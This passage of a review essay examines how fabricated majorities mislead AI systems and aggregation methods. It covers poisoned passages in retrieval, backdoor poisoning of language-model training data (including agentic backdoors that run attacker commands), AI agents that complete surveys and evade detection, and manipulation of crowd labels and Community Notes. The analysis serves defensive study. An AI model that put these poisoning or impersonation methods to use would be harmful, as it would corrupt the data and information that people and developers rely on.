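Lee and Kim examined what happens when fake passages outnumber useful ones, and whether it matters that the fakes differ from each other. For each of 2,982 questions, an 8-billion-parameter language model wrote six passages of about 100 words each to support the same false answer. A second, larger model rejected sets in which too many passages supported only the right answer. Lee and Kim also checked 100 sets by hand and found that in 92, most of the passages supported the false answer. For comparison, they prepared sets of six almost identical passages.

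They first used 500 of the questions to test whether filters could catch the two kinds of set. A word-overlap filter compares two passages by the words they share. An embedding filter compares them by meaning, with the kind of similarity score that Jiang and colleagues used for model outputs.

| Filter | Copies caught | Varied sets caught | False alarms on genuine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 100% | 0% | Not given |
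| Embedding, most sensitive | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding, medium | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding, least sensitive | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The word-overlap filter is useless against the varied passages. The embedding filter looks much better, but it may remove more honest material than the last column suggests. The detection rates are for sets of six passages, which contain 15 pairs, while the false-alarm rates are for single pairs of genuine passages on the same topic. If one suspicious pair is enough to flag a set, and pairs behave roughly independently, a false-alarm rate of 1.8% per pair would flag about 24% of honest sets of six, and a rate of 12.1% would flag about 86%.

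Another filter flagged text that a small language model could easily predict. It caught 95.7% of the copies and 99.0% of the varied sets. Lee and Kim give no false-alarm rate for it, and plain human writing can also be predictable, so the result does not show that the filter would be usable.

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), a study of slanted document collections, illustrates a weakness in similarity filters. It compared 588 injected documents, which took the same side but expressed it differently, with 1,478 documents by human authors. A strict near-duplicate check flagged none of the injected documents and six of the human ones. More sensitive filters risk flagging honest writers, who also produce similar texts when they describe the same facts.

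Lee and Kim then tested how the fakes affected answers. To remove the influence of the search engine, they fixed the ten passages that the model read: six fakes, two that supported the right answer and two that supported neither. The table gives the results for one 72-billion-parameter model on the 500 questions.

| Model's response | Six copies | Six varied passages |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
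| Attacker's false answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Another wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The model gave the attacker's answer almost six times as often with varied passages as with copies, possibly because it treated differently worded passages as separate sources, although all six had the same origin. However, it gave the right answer slightly less often with copies than with varied passages. Variety may therefore not help an attacker who only wants to stop people from getting the right answer, but it greatly helps one who wants them to believe a particular falsehood.

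Six of the ten passages were fake by design, so the 22.8% measures how a model handles a fake majority, not how often an attacker could create one. The figure is also much lower than a simple vote would give, since six passages supported the false answer and two supported the right one. If the model read each passage correctly, a vote would choose the false answer almost every time. The model often declined to answer instead, which a vote cannot do.

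When Lee and Kim let ordinary search engines choose the ten passages, about four were fake. Without an attack, five models gave the attacker's answer in about 1% of cases and the right answer in 28% to 47%. With the fakes, they gave the attacker's answer in 15% to 22% of cases and the right answer in 19% to 35%. When six fakes were placed in fixed positions, the same models gave the false answer in 16% to 22% of cases. Fakes could therefore mislead the models without making up a majority of the passages, and adding more fakes mainly reduced the number of right answers.

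### Collection size and retrieved share

Adding honest documents to a collection does little to dilute the fakes, because a search engine selects documents for their relevance to the question and an attacker writes the fakes to be relevant. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested collections of between 100,000 and 21 million passages. From the smallest collection to the largest, the share of searches that returned a poisoned passage in the top ten fell only from 86% to 74%. The attack's effect on the model's answers fell more, by 18 percentage points, perhaps because the other retrieved passages were better.

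The share of fakes among the passages a system retrieves matters more. *FORGE* (2026) studied research agents, which break a question into smaller tasks and search for each one. Single fake documents had little effect. A coordinated set could pass for support from several sources, and its success rate reached 26.4% when five fakes competed with genuine documents. Without competing evidence, two or three fakes were enough for a high success rate. The tests covered only 25 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

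A system can retrieve more passages and filter them before the model reads them. To test one such filter, *TRIS* (2026) retrieved 50 passages per question. With five fakes per question, the attack succeeded 66% of the time without the filter and 8% with it. With 20 fakes, the rates were 56% and 4%, though this test had only 25 questions. Even 20 fakes are a minority of 50 passages, so these results do not show how well the filter works when most passages are fake. When the system retrieved only five passages, the attack succeeded at least 85% of the time despite the filter.

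### Training without a fake majority

Fakes can influence training with an even smaller share of the documents. Researchers used to express the amount needed to poison a model as a percentage of its training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in one recent study. Measuring the danger this way suggested that larger models, which train on more data, were harder to poison.

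Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They gave the larger models proportionally more text. The poison planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by the trigger and randomly chosen tokens, so no generative model wrote the poison.

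The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The attack's success therefore depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training text.

A tiny minority of poisoned documents in a training set can affect a model because they are the majority of the documents that contain the trigger. Honest documents almost never contain it, so the attacker supplies nearly all the evidence about what should follow it. The billions of other documents are about other things and do not contradict the poison.

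Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general model into an assistant. They used harmful answers generated by language models to teach models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training would survive realistic safety training. In one test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

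In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of poison written by a language model survive later clean training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write documents on many technical topics and in many styles, all teaching the same hidden behaviour of running a command chosen by the attacker. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to act as computer assistants.

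When poison made up 0.1% of the original text and the trigger was a kind of phrase users might write themselves, the smallest, middle and largest final models ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13%, 52% and 93% of test prompts, respectively. With a rare trigger, the rates were 2%, 4% and 11%. The models' scores on ordinary tasks did not reveal the backdoor.

These results support the worry that larger models may be easier to poison, but not the idea that 250 documents are always enough. At a poisoning rate of 0.0005% (2,500 documents), the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model. Hu and colleagues ran this test only once. A behaviour that involves actions and has to survive later training may need far more poisoned documents than gibberish output does.

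Smaller studies have also produced mixed results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model reveal the private data used to fine-tune it. With 100 poisoned examples, one model reproduced nearly exact text at a rate that stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% as the fine-tuning data grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples, which fits the constant-number finding. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested adapters, which are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour, and found that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

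*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found the opposite for simple backdoors whose triggers the attacker had not optimised. The most basic kind worked reliably only in a model with half a billion parameters. Another kind survived later fine-tuning up to 91% of the time in that model, but 4% of the time in a model three times as large. The effect of model size therefore seems to depend on the type of backdoor and on the later training.

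An attacker could probably place a few hundred documents in a training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. Hu and colleagues cite Graf and co-authors (2026), who found that poisoned content can get through realistic systems for collecting web text. One person could write 250 documents without a generative model. Generative models are more useful for making thousands of documents that read like ordinary prose and give a filter little to detect.

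Partition voting might help here even when an attacker inserts more poisoned documents than its guarantee covers. If 250 poisoned documents were spread over 1,000 parts, most parts would receive none and few would receive more than one. If each model needed about 250, an attacker would need about 125,000 to control half of the votes. This estimate is an extrapolation. Nobody in these studies trained language models this way, and a small model trained on little text might learn a backdoor from fewer documents.

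### Clean data that strengthens poison

Souly and colleagues found that mixing clean data with the poison did little to weaken it. Clean data can even make the poison work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers for users named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. When the fine-tuning data also included 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had generated for other users, the fine-tuned model answered 72% of Michael's ordinary questions in German and none of the other users' questions.

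Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples tell the model what to associate with the hidden trait. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the training cannot separate their effects. The clean data contain the same task without the name or the trait, which leaves the name as the likely cause. Their simplified formula for the share of the trait that the model learns is

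*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qm*))

*p* is the number of poisoned examples and *m* the number of clean ones. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. With 5,000 poisoned examples, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is about 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task (*q* = 1) raises *L* to 76%, while adding unrelated clean data (*q* = 0) leaves it at 3%. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the close match with the experiment is not independent evidence for the formula.

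The effect also appeared without model-generated poison. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned models on 600 outdated bird names from a nineteenth-century book, each given in reply to a user called Michael. At most 10% of the models' later replies to Michael had a nineteenth-century style. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received bird names still in use raised this to 72% in one model and 77% in another. A small classifier of handwritten digits, trained on 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch, misread 9.8% of other digits that had the patch. Adding 9,000 clean digits to its training set raised this to 60.5%.

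The tests with language models covered only fine-tuning, on two small models. In the German test, the effect appeared in the main model only with at least about 500 poisoned examples, and it disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which clean data weakened poison or made no difference, so their finding does not mean that clean data are usually harmful. But a developer cannot assume that a dataset is safe because a model trained on it alone behaves well, or that adding a large honest majority will dilute whatever is wrong with it.

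Inspecting the data can also fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that generated training data could pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Poison in synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data written by other models. A poisoned model could in principle pass the poison on to every model that learns from its output. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned an 8-billion-parameter model, asked it ordinary questions and measured how many of its answers contained the poison.

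Standard poisoning attacks hardly spread through synthetic data. Even when an attack had worked well on the first model, the poison appeared in at most about 1% of the synthetic answers, and usually in far fewer. This is because a poisoned model misbehaves only on certain subjects or after a trigger, and few ordinary questions involve either. In the question sets that Liang and colleagues examined, at most 0.24% of questions were relevant to the poison. A small attack can work because it needs a majority only among the examples on its subject or with its trigger, but this narrow focus also limits its spread.

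Liang and colleagues then designed an attack that does spread. It inserts the attacker's message into training examples about other subjects, instead of adding separate poisoned examples, so the model learns to include the message in unrelated answers. Some versions insert the message by a fixed rule, while others use a language model to write text connecting it to its surroundings. With 2% of the first model's training data poisoned, the message often appeared in more than half of the synthetic answers, and in up to 88%.

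Designing the backdoor to spread had drawbacks for the attacker. A standard backdoor that made the first model give negative responses worked 99.5% of the time, but the version designed to spread worked only 57% of the time. Splitting the poisoned examples evenly between the two versions largely solved this problem, at least in the first model. A message that keeps appearing in unrelated answers should also be easier to notice than a backdoor. Liang and colleagues tried to detect it by looking for sudden changes in how predictable the text was. This caught 87% of poisoned examples when the attacker inserted the message at random, but about 30% when the insertion was more careful. It also wrongly flagged 14% of clean examples.

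Synthetic data can create a false majority without any fake accounts. If a developer uses a poisoned model to write a million different answers, a simple count would treat them as a million separate contributions, even though all the answers that repeat the attacker's message trace back to the same source.

### Evidence from the open web

Outside controlled experiments, the most discussed case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that promote the Russian government's views in many languages. The sites mostly republish and translate material from Russian state media and social media channels, so their articles are closer to copies than to newly generated documents. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the sites publish at least 3.6 million articles a year, far more than their small human readership would justify. It suggested that the sites might really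 be aimed at the systems that collect text for AI models.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported an audit in which it asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers, rejected them in 48% and gave no useful answer in 18%. Some answers linked directly to the network's articles. NewsGuard concluded that the network had succeeded in influencing the chatbots.

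Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* They tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. They argued that chatbots mostly cite such sites when reliable outlets have written little about the subject. On this view, the network does not change what the models say more generally.

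The two rates are not directly comparable. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, and some of its questions assumed the false claim was true or asked the chatbot to write about it as fact. This is a reasonable way to find failures, but it overstates how often an ordinary user would encounter one. The second audit was small, so it cannot rule out a larger effect on some subjects. Neither audit could examine the models' training data, and links to the network's articles are stronger evidence that a chatbot retrieved them through search than that it was trained on them.

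Gaps in coverage are the more convincing explanation, and one that fits the retrieval experiments. Millions of articles are still a tiny share of the web, but a dozen may be most of what a search returns on an obscure claim. Such gaps are less alarming than a general takeover of chatbots, but they are still a problem for majority-based defences such as RobustRAG, which needs useful honest passages to outnumber fakes. More reliable coverage would help on a particular subject, but attackers can choose subjects faster than journalists can cover them.

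A made-up subject is the extreme case. In March 2026, China's annual consumer-rights television broadcast featured a fictitious wristband that had been promoted with material aimed at AI search tools, though one broadcast does not show how common the practice is. No honest reviewer can have tested a product that does not exist, so nearly every page that describes it will come from the promoter, who needs very few pages for a majority. A search tool that checks whether sources agree would find that these do. A more useful warning sign would be that they all lead back to the seller.

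## Fake labels, ratings and votes

A fake label or rating can be a single click, so it doesn't need to be well written. Companies that buy labels often give careful workers more weight than those who click at random. But the companies don't know the right answers in advance, so they have to judge workers by how often they agree with each other, and a group of fake workers can arrange to give the same answers.

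### Judging workers by agreement

The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, keeps a table for each worker that shows how often they confuse one answer with another, such as writing "dog" when the picture shows a cat. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, describe it as a loop that uses the tables to estimate the probability of each answer to each question, uses those probabilities to correct the tables, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Truth discovery is a family of similar methods for conflicting claims in databases or on websites, with sources in place of workers.

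In a simplified version, five honest workers label 100 pictures as cats or dogs. Each is right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes. Some fakes join them and give every picture the wrong label. The algorithm starts with a majority vote and finds the share *s* of pictures on which each worker agrees with the result. It gives the worker a weight of

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

and then repeats the vote with these weights until nothing changes. A worker who agrees less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote counts against the answer they chose.

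With four fakes, the right label wins the first vote only if all five honest workers are right, which happens on about 17 of the 100 pictures. The fakes agree with the result on the other 83. Each honest worker agrees with it on only 47, which are the 17 that all five got right and the 30 that this worker got wrong. The fakes therefore get a large positive weight, and the honest workers get a slightly negative one. The fakes then decide every picture in the next vote, so they look 100% reliable and the honest workers look 30% reliable.

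With two fakes, the first vote is right on about 53 pictures. The fakes agree with the result on 47 and each honest worker agrees on 68, so the algorithm gives the fakes a negative weight. As the estimates improve, they show that the fakes are always wrong. Because each question has only two possible answers, the algorithm can reverse the fakes' answers to get the right ones, so it does better than it would have without them.

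| Fakes among five honest workers | Right labels, majority vote | Right labels, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 84 |
| 2 | 53 | 100 |
| 4 | 17 | 0 |

Four fakes are still a minority of nine workers. They win because the honest workers disagree with each other and the fakes do not.

A more careful attacker would label most pictures correctly and lie about only a few. A worker who is right 90% of the time should get a weight of about 2.2, and one who is right 70% of the time should get 0.85. Two fake workers who label 90 of 100 pictures correctly and lie about the other ten would have a combined weight of 4.4, enough to overrule five honest 70% workers who all agree, because their combined weight is 4.2. Building such a record used to take as much effort as doing the job. A language model that labels well can now build it, so the attacker only has to choose which ten pictures to lie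 about.

### Four truth-discovery algorithms

*Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues, 2026) tested four truth-discovery algorithms (TruthFinder, CRH, CATD and ACCU) against groups of Sybils. One dataset had 1,000 two-choice questions about sentiment, each with about 20 responses from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. A script, not a generative model, made all the Sybils give the same wrong answer. The table shows the share of questions each algorithm got right.

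| Sybils per question | TruthFinder | CRH | CATD | ACCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| 5 | 0.557 | 0.951 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.494 | 0.951 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 20 | 0.482 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

ACCU behaved like the example with cats and dogs. Adding five Sybils made it perfectly accurate, but adding ten made it wrong every time, even though they gave only a third of the responses. TruthFinder became less accurate as soon as Sybils were added, because it treats agreement between sources as a reason to trust them.

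With up to five Sybils per question, the weighting methods CRH, CATD and ACCU beat a plain majority vote by 4 to 26 percentage points. With ten, CATD and ACCU did 29 points worse than the plain vote.

Maguluri and colleagues argue that these algorithms fail once a question has about as many Sybils as honest workers who answer it correctly. Questions here typically had 14 such workers, so the researchers predicted failure at between 14 and 20 Sybils. CATD and ACCU failed earlier than predicted, by ten Sybils.

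The rule worked better on a second dataset, in which bookshops listed who wrote each book. The algorithms treated "O'Leary, Timothy J." and "Timothy J O'Leary" as different answers, so typically only four shops counted as agreeing on the right author. Adding ten Sybils cut accuracy from 53–58% to 1–23%. When each Sybil named a different wrong author, ten lowered accuracy no more than one did.

The researchers were promoting their own database, which ranks sources by evidence from outside the vote. For the sentiment questions, it relied on workers who had done well on a separate 20-question test. Its accuracy stayed at 0.927 no matter how many Sybils joined, because the Sybils had not taken the test. The researchers accept that an attacker who first passed the test would defeat the system. Someone with a good language model would have little trouble passing it.

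### Model output in crowd work

Many crowd workers already use language models without telling the researchers who pay them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowd workers for written answers, 44 had seen answers they believed a model had written. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests some of the less experienced researchers had failed to notice such answers.

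The evidence behind these reports was often weak. The most common signs were a style that seemed typical of AI and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64% of the 44. About a third had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar. Nine had workers who admitted using a model. Most of the 44 removed the suspect answers, but 14% kept them without any special treatment.

The survey doesn't show what share of crowd answers comes from models, and researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to respond. Velutharambath and colleagues cite two studies with more direct figures. One estimated that 30% to 40% of crowd workers relied on models to produce text. In the other, 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, said they used models for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural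 research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. This is weaker evidence, since people also copy text to translate it or look something up. Nine of the 155 researchers who answered the survey said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it.

### Agents that take surveys

A worker who asks a chatbot for help is still one person with one account, but Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes whole surveys by itself. The program used OpenAI's o4-mini to answer as an invented person with an age, income, education and home state, and kept track of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. It also usually declined tasks that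 few humans can do, such as reciting the US Constitution.

One added sentence was enough to bias the answers. When Westwood instructed the model never to answer in a way that was negative toward China, the share of invented people who named China as America's main military rival fell from 86% to 12%.

Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents would have been enough to change who was leading in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election. The polls averaged 1,599 people. The number of fakes only has to exceed the leader's margin. A one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 is 16 people, so 17 fakes would reverse it.

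Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that this was much less than an existential threat. Westwood had shown that an agent could complete a survey once someone gave it the link, but not that it could join a survey company's panel, keep up an identity there and take part repeatedly without getting caught. Companies such as Prolific check devices and compare each participant's behaviour over time. Rothschild and colleagues also criticised Westwood for withholding the program's code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. But their distinction between completing a survey and operating undetected in a panel is sound, and Westwood also wrote that an attacker would need accounts and would have to get them selected.

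A similar dispute began when one group suggested that unusual response times in a Prolific dataset might come from bots. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* replied that such times do not imply bots. The group accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but maintained that the danger was real.

The best evidence on how common these agents are comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (October 2026). They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, then kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely failed. The most effective test was based on typing, for example whether text appeared with too few keystrokes. They then ran the survey on seven platforms.

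| Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person. MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, had by far the worst rate. People who look up answers or paste text can also fail, so these figures are not exact counts of agents.

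Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific that found lower rates, flagging under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Prolific has a stake in the result, and Westwood objected that outsiders could not check its detection tool. The study also used only participants with high approval ratings. The flagged answers were much worse than those of current chatbots, so many may have come from older scripted bots. Both studies found that MTurk was much worse than the rest.

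Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also asked independent experts to build agents that could avoid detection. Six agents built without knowledge of the tests were caught every time. A seventh, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, against 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. The researchers conclude that nobody would use it to earn money.

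That is reassuring about people who want the dollar, but not about someone who wants to change the result. Running the 52 respondents in Westwood's hardest case would cost about $324, at $6.23 each. The larger obstacle would be getting 52 accounts into a well-run panel, as Rothschild and colleagues argued.

A survey open to anyone lacks this protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey about foot care from September 2025. The researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. During the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. If they were right, honest responses became a minority within days.

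### Copying one model and working to a plan

Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that the people who use agents to take surveys mostly want to earn a few dollars, and that they have no interest in the results. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, much of what looks like bot activity comes from people abroad who answer surveys for money, some of whom buy and sell MTurk worker accounts.

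Lazy workers can still undermine a majority vote without planning to. If three of five workers paste answers from a model that is right 80% of the time, the majority is also right 80% of the time. Five independent workers who are each right 70% of the time would produce a correct majority 84% of the time. The difference may be acceptable for factual labels. It is worse when the company wants to know what people think, because three of the five opinions then come from the same model. A method that weights workers by agreement would also rate the three copiers above the two people who did the work.

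An attacker who controls many fake contributors can choose the answer they give. They can all give an answer that no model would give, or answer honestly until an important question comes up. Defenders can predict the answers of a lazy worker who copies from a model by running the same model, but this won't reveal what an attacker has planned. Copying is therefore the easier problem, and recent work has made some progress on it.

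### Agreement beyond the model's answers

Multiple-choice labels contain no writing style to examine. Peer prediction instead scores workers by how well their answers predict other workers' answers, without needing to know the correct answers. In one version, a worker gains a point for matching a peer's answer to the same question and loses a point for matching the peer's answer to a different question. The penalty stops workers from scoring well by always giving the most common answer.

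Two workers can be scored by how often they agree on the same comment, minus how often their labels for two different comments match. This fails if workers copy a model. Suppose a model calls half of a set of comments toxic. Two workers who copy it agree on every comment, and their labels for two different comments match half the time, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two careful people might agree on 80% of comments and also match half the time on different comments, so they would score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

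Zhang, Pang and colleagues fixed this by having the company label the comments with a model too. The scoring then compares only comments that the company's model labelled the same way, so it rewards only agreement beyond what those labels explain. Among comments that the model labels toxic, the two copiers always answer "toxic", so they always match, on the same comment and on different ones, and score 1 − 1 = 0. The careful pair might now match 60% of the time on different comments, because people partly agree with the model, and so score 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

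The copiers score zero here because their labels are identical to the company's. In practice, a model can give different answers when asked twice, and workers may use a different model from the company's. Zhang, Pang and colleagues worked out that the method can reliably guard against every kind of cheating only if the company's labels account for nearly all the agreement between the cheaters' models, and between those models and the truth. In tests with five models, this condition usually failed. Even two sets of labels from the same model had more in common than a third set could account for.

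A weaker condition is enough for naive strategies, in which a worker answers some questions honestly and copies a model or guesses on the rest. After allowing for the company's labels, people must agree with each other more than the cheaters' models agree with each other or with people. This generally held when the company used the same model as the cheaters. On one task, GPT-4's labels matched human labels better than two experts' labels matched each other, but the order reversed once the scoring allowed for a separate set of GPT-4 labels.

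They then replaced some workers in real datasets with three kinds of simulated cheaters: some copied GPT-4, some guessed, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. Each kind made up between 0% and 20% of all workers. The table shows how well each method separated the real workers from the cheaters, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | Dawid-Skene | Peer prediction | Peer prediction with model labels |
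|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Comparing two model answers | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The gain was small for comments and large for comparing answers. On that task, the new method scored at least 0.77 in nine out of ten mixtures of cheaters, compared with 0.41 for Dawid-Skene, which is worse than guessing. The company usually needed to label only about half the questions itself to beat ordinary peer prediction. Dawid-Skene often did better when nobody copied a model.

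The guarantee does not cover workers who do the task and then combine their own answer with a model's, for instance by answering "toxic" if either answer is "toxic". Zhang, Pang and colleagues proved that in some situations this earns more than answering honestly, because the combined answers agree more reliably than the honest ones. They consider this impractical for workers trying to avoid effort, who would still have to do the task. They suggest that catching it may require checking many answers against the truth.

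Sybils can beat the method more simply by sharing a private list that marks half the comments as toxic and has nothing to do with any model. Two members of the group then score 0.5 when the company compares them with each other, even after it allows for the model's labels. A member compared with an honest worker scores 0. If two honest workers score 0.2 and the company chooses peers at random, the group's average passes the honest workers' average once the group makes up about 29% of the crowd.

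Other forms of peer prediction have the same weakness to some degree. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) analyses a network of eight reporters who submit measurements. If some of them shift their reports by the same amount, they lose points for moving further from the others. The penalty shrinks as more reporters join the shift and disappears when all eight do. Even a smaller group shifts the network's estimate, so an attacker who cares more about the estimate than the points can accept the penalty.

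### Community Notes

Bridging algorithms respond to false majorities by taking into account who agrees, as well as how many. The best-known one runs Community Notes on the social network X, where users write short notes correcting misleading posts and other users rate these notes. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta uses a similar system.

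Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, examined its core. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

where μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the user is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a single scale, which usually corresponds to left and right in politics. The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for extreme ones. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the support that shared views do not explain. A note qualifies as helpful if its *i*ₙ is above about 0.40.

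For a single note, this amounts to drawing a straight line through a graph of ratings against users' positions and reading its height in the middle. Suppose 90 users at −0.5 rate a note 1 and ten users at +0.5 rate it 0. Nine-tenths of the ratings are favourable, but the line runs from 1 down to 0 and its height in the middle is only 0.5. Leaving aside the penalty, it would still be 0.5 if fake accounts raised the number of approving users at −0.5 from 90 to 9,000.

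A few fake users on the other side have a large effect. If ten fake users at +0.5 rate the note 1, the average on that side rises from 0 to 0.5 and the height in the middle rises to 0.75. The algorithm subtracts μ and the users' generosity from this height to get *i*ₙ. The fakes are 10 of the 110 raters, but they are half of those on the side where the note lacked support. Bridging therefore protects against a false majority overall, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever appears to hold the less common view.

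Accounts can appear to hold any view because the algorithm infers a user's position entirely from past ratings. If an account rates old notes the way a conservative would, the algorithm classes it as conservative. In a simulation, Selvam and colleagues gave 100 fake accounts different target positions and had each rate 100 existing notes to match. The accounts' inferred positions were spread from −0.4 to 0.4. A formula, not a generative model, chose the ratings.

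They then used X's published data to calculate how many extra ratings would push recent notes over the threshold. The table gives the share of these notes that would need fewer than ten.

| Notes with a score | Using positions from −0.4 to 0.4 | Using positions from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
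| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

For notes of below-median quality, 7.0% is the better-supported figure because it uses only positions that the simulated accounts reached. The 10.7% figure requires more extreme positions, which some real users hold. Notes that the algorithm had already judged unhelpful were safe from attacks of this size.

The analysis also showed that the formula can raise a note's score in response to a "not helpful" rating. If a note's supporters are all at −0.5, a "not helpful" rating from someone at −1 tilts the line so that it is higher in the middle.

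Selvam and colleagues estimated that manipulating one note with ten ratings would cost $30.50, based on $3 a month for each of ten accounts and 5 cents of labour per rating. This leaves out the time needed to build the accounts' histories. Giving each account 100 past ratings at 5 cents each would add $50 in total, which is still cheap, and an attacker could reuse the accounts on other notes.

These numbers describe the core formula, but the real site has further safeguards. X looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both measures work better against accounts that an attacker keeps reusing. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, but accounts spread across the scale meet this requirement automatically. Once a bad note becomes visible, real users may vote it back down. The researchers did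 not manipulate any notes on the live site, so the simulation doesn't show how often an attack would get past these safeguards.

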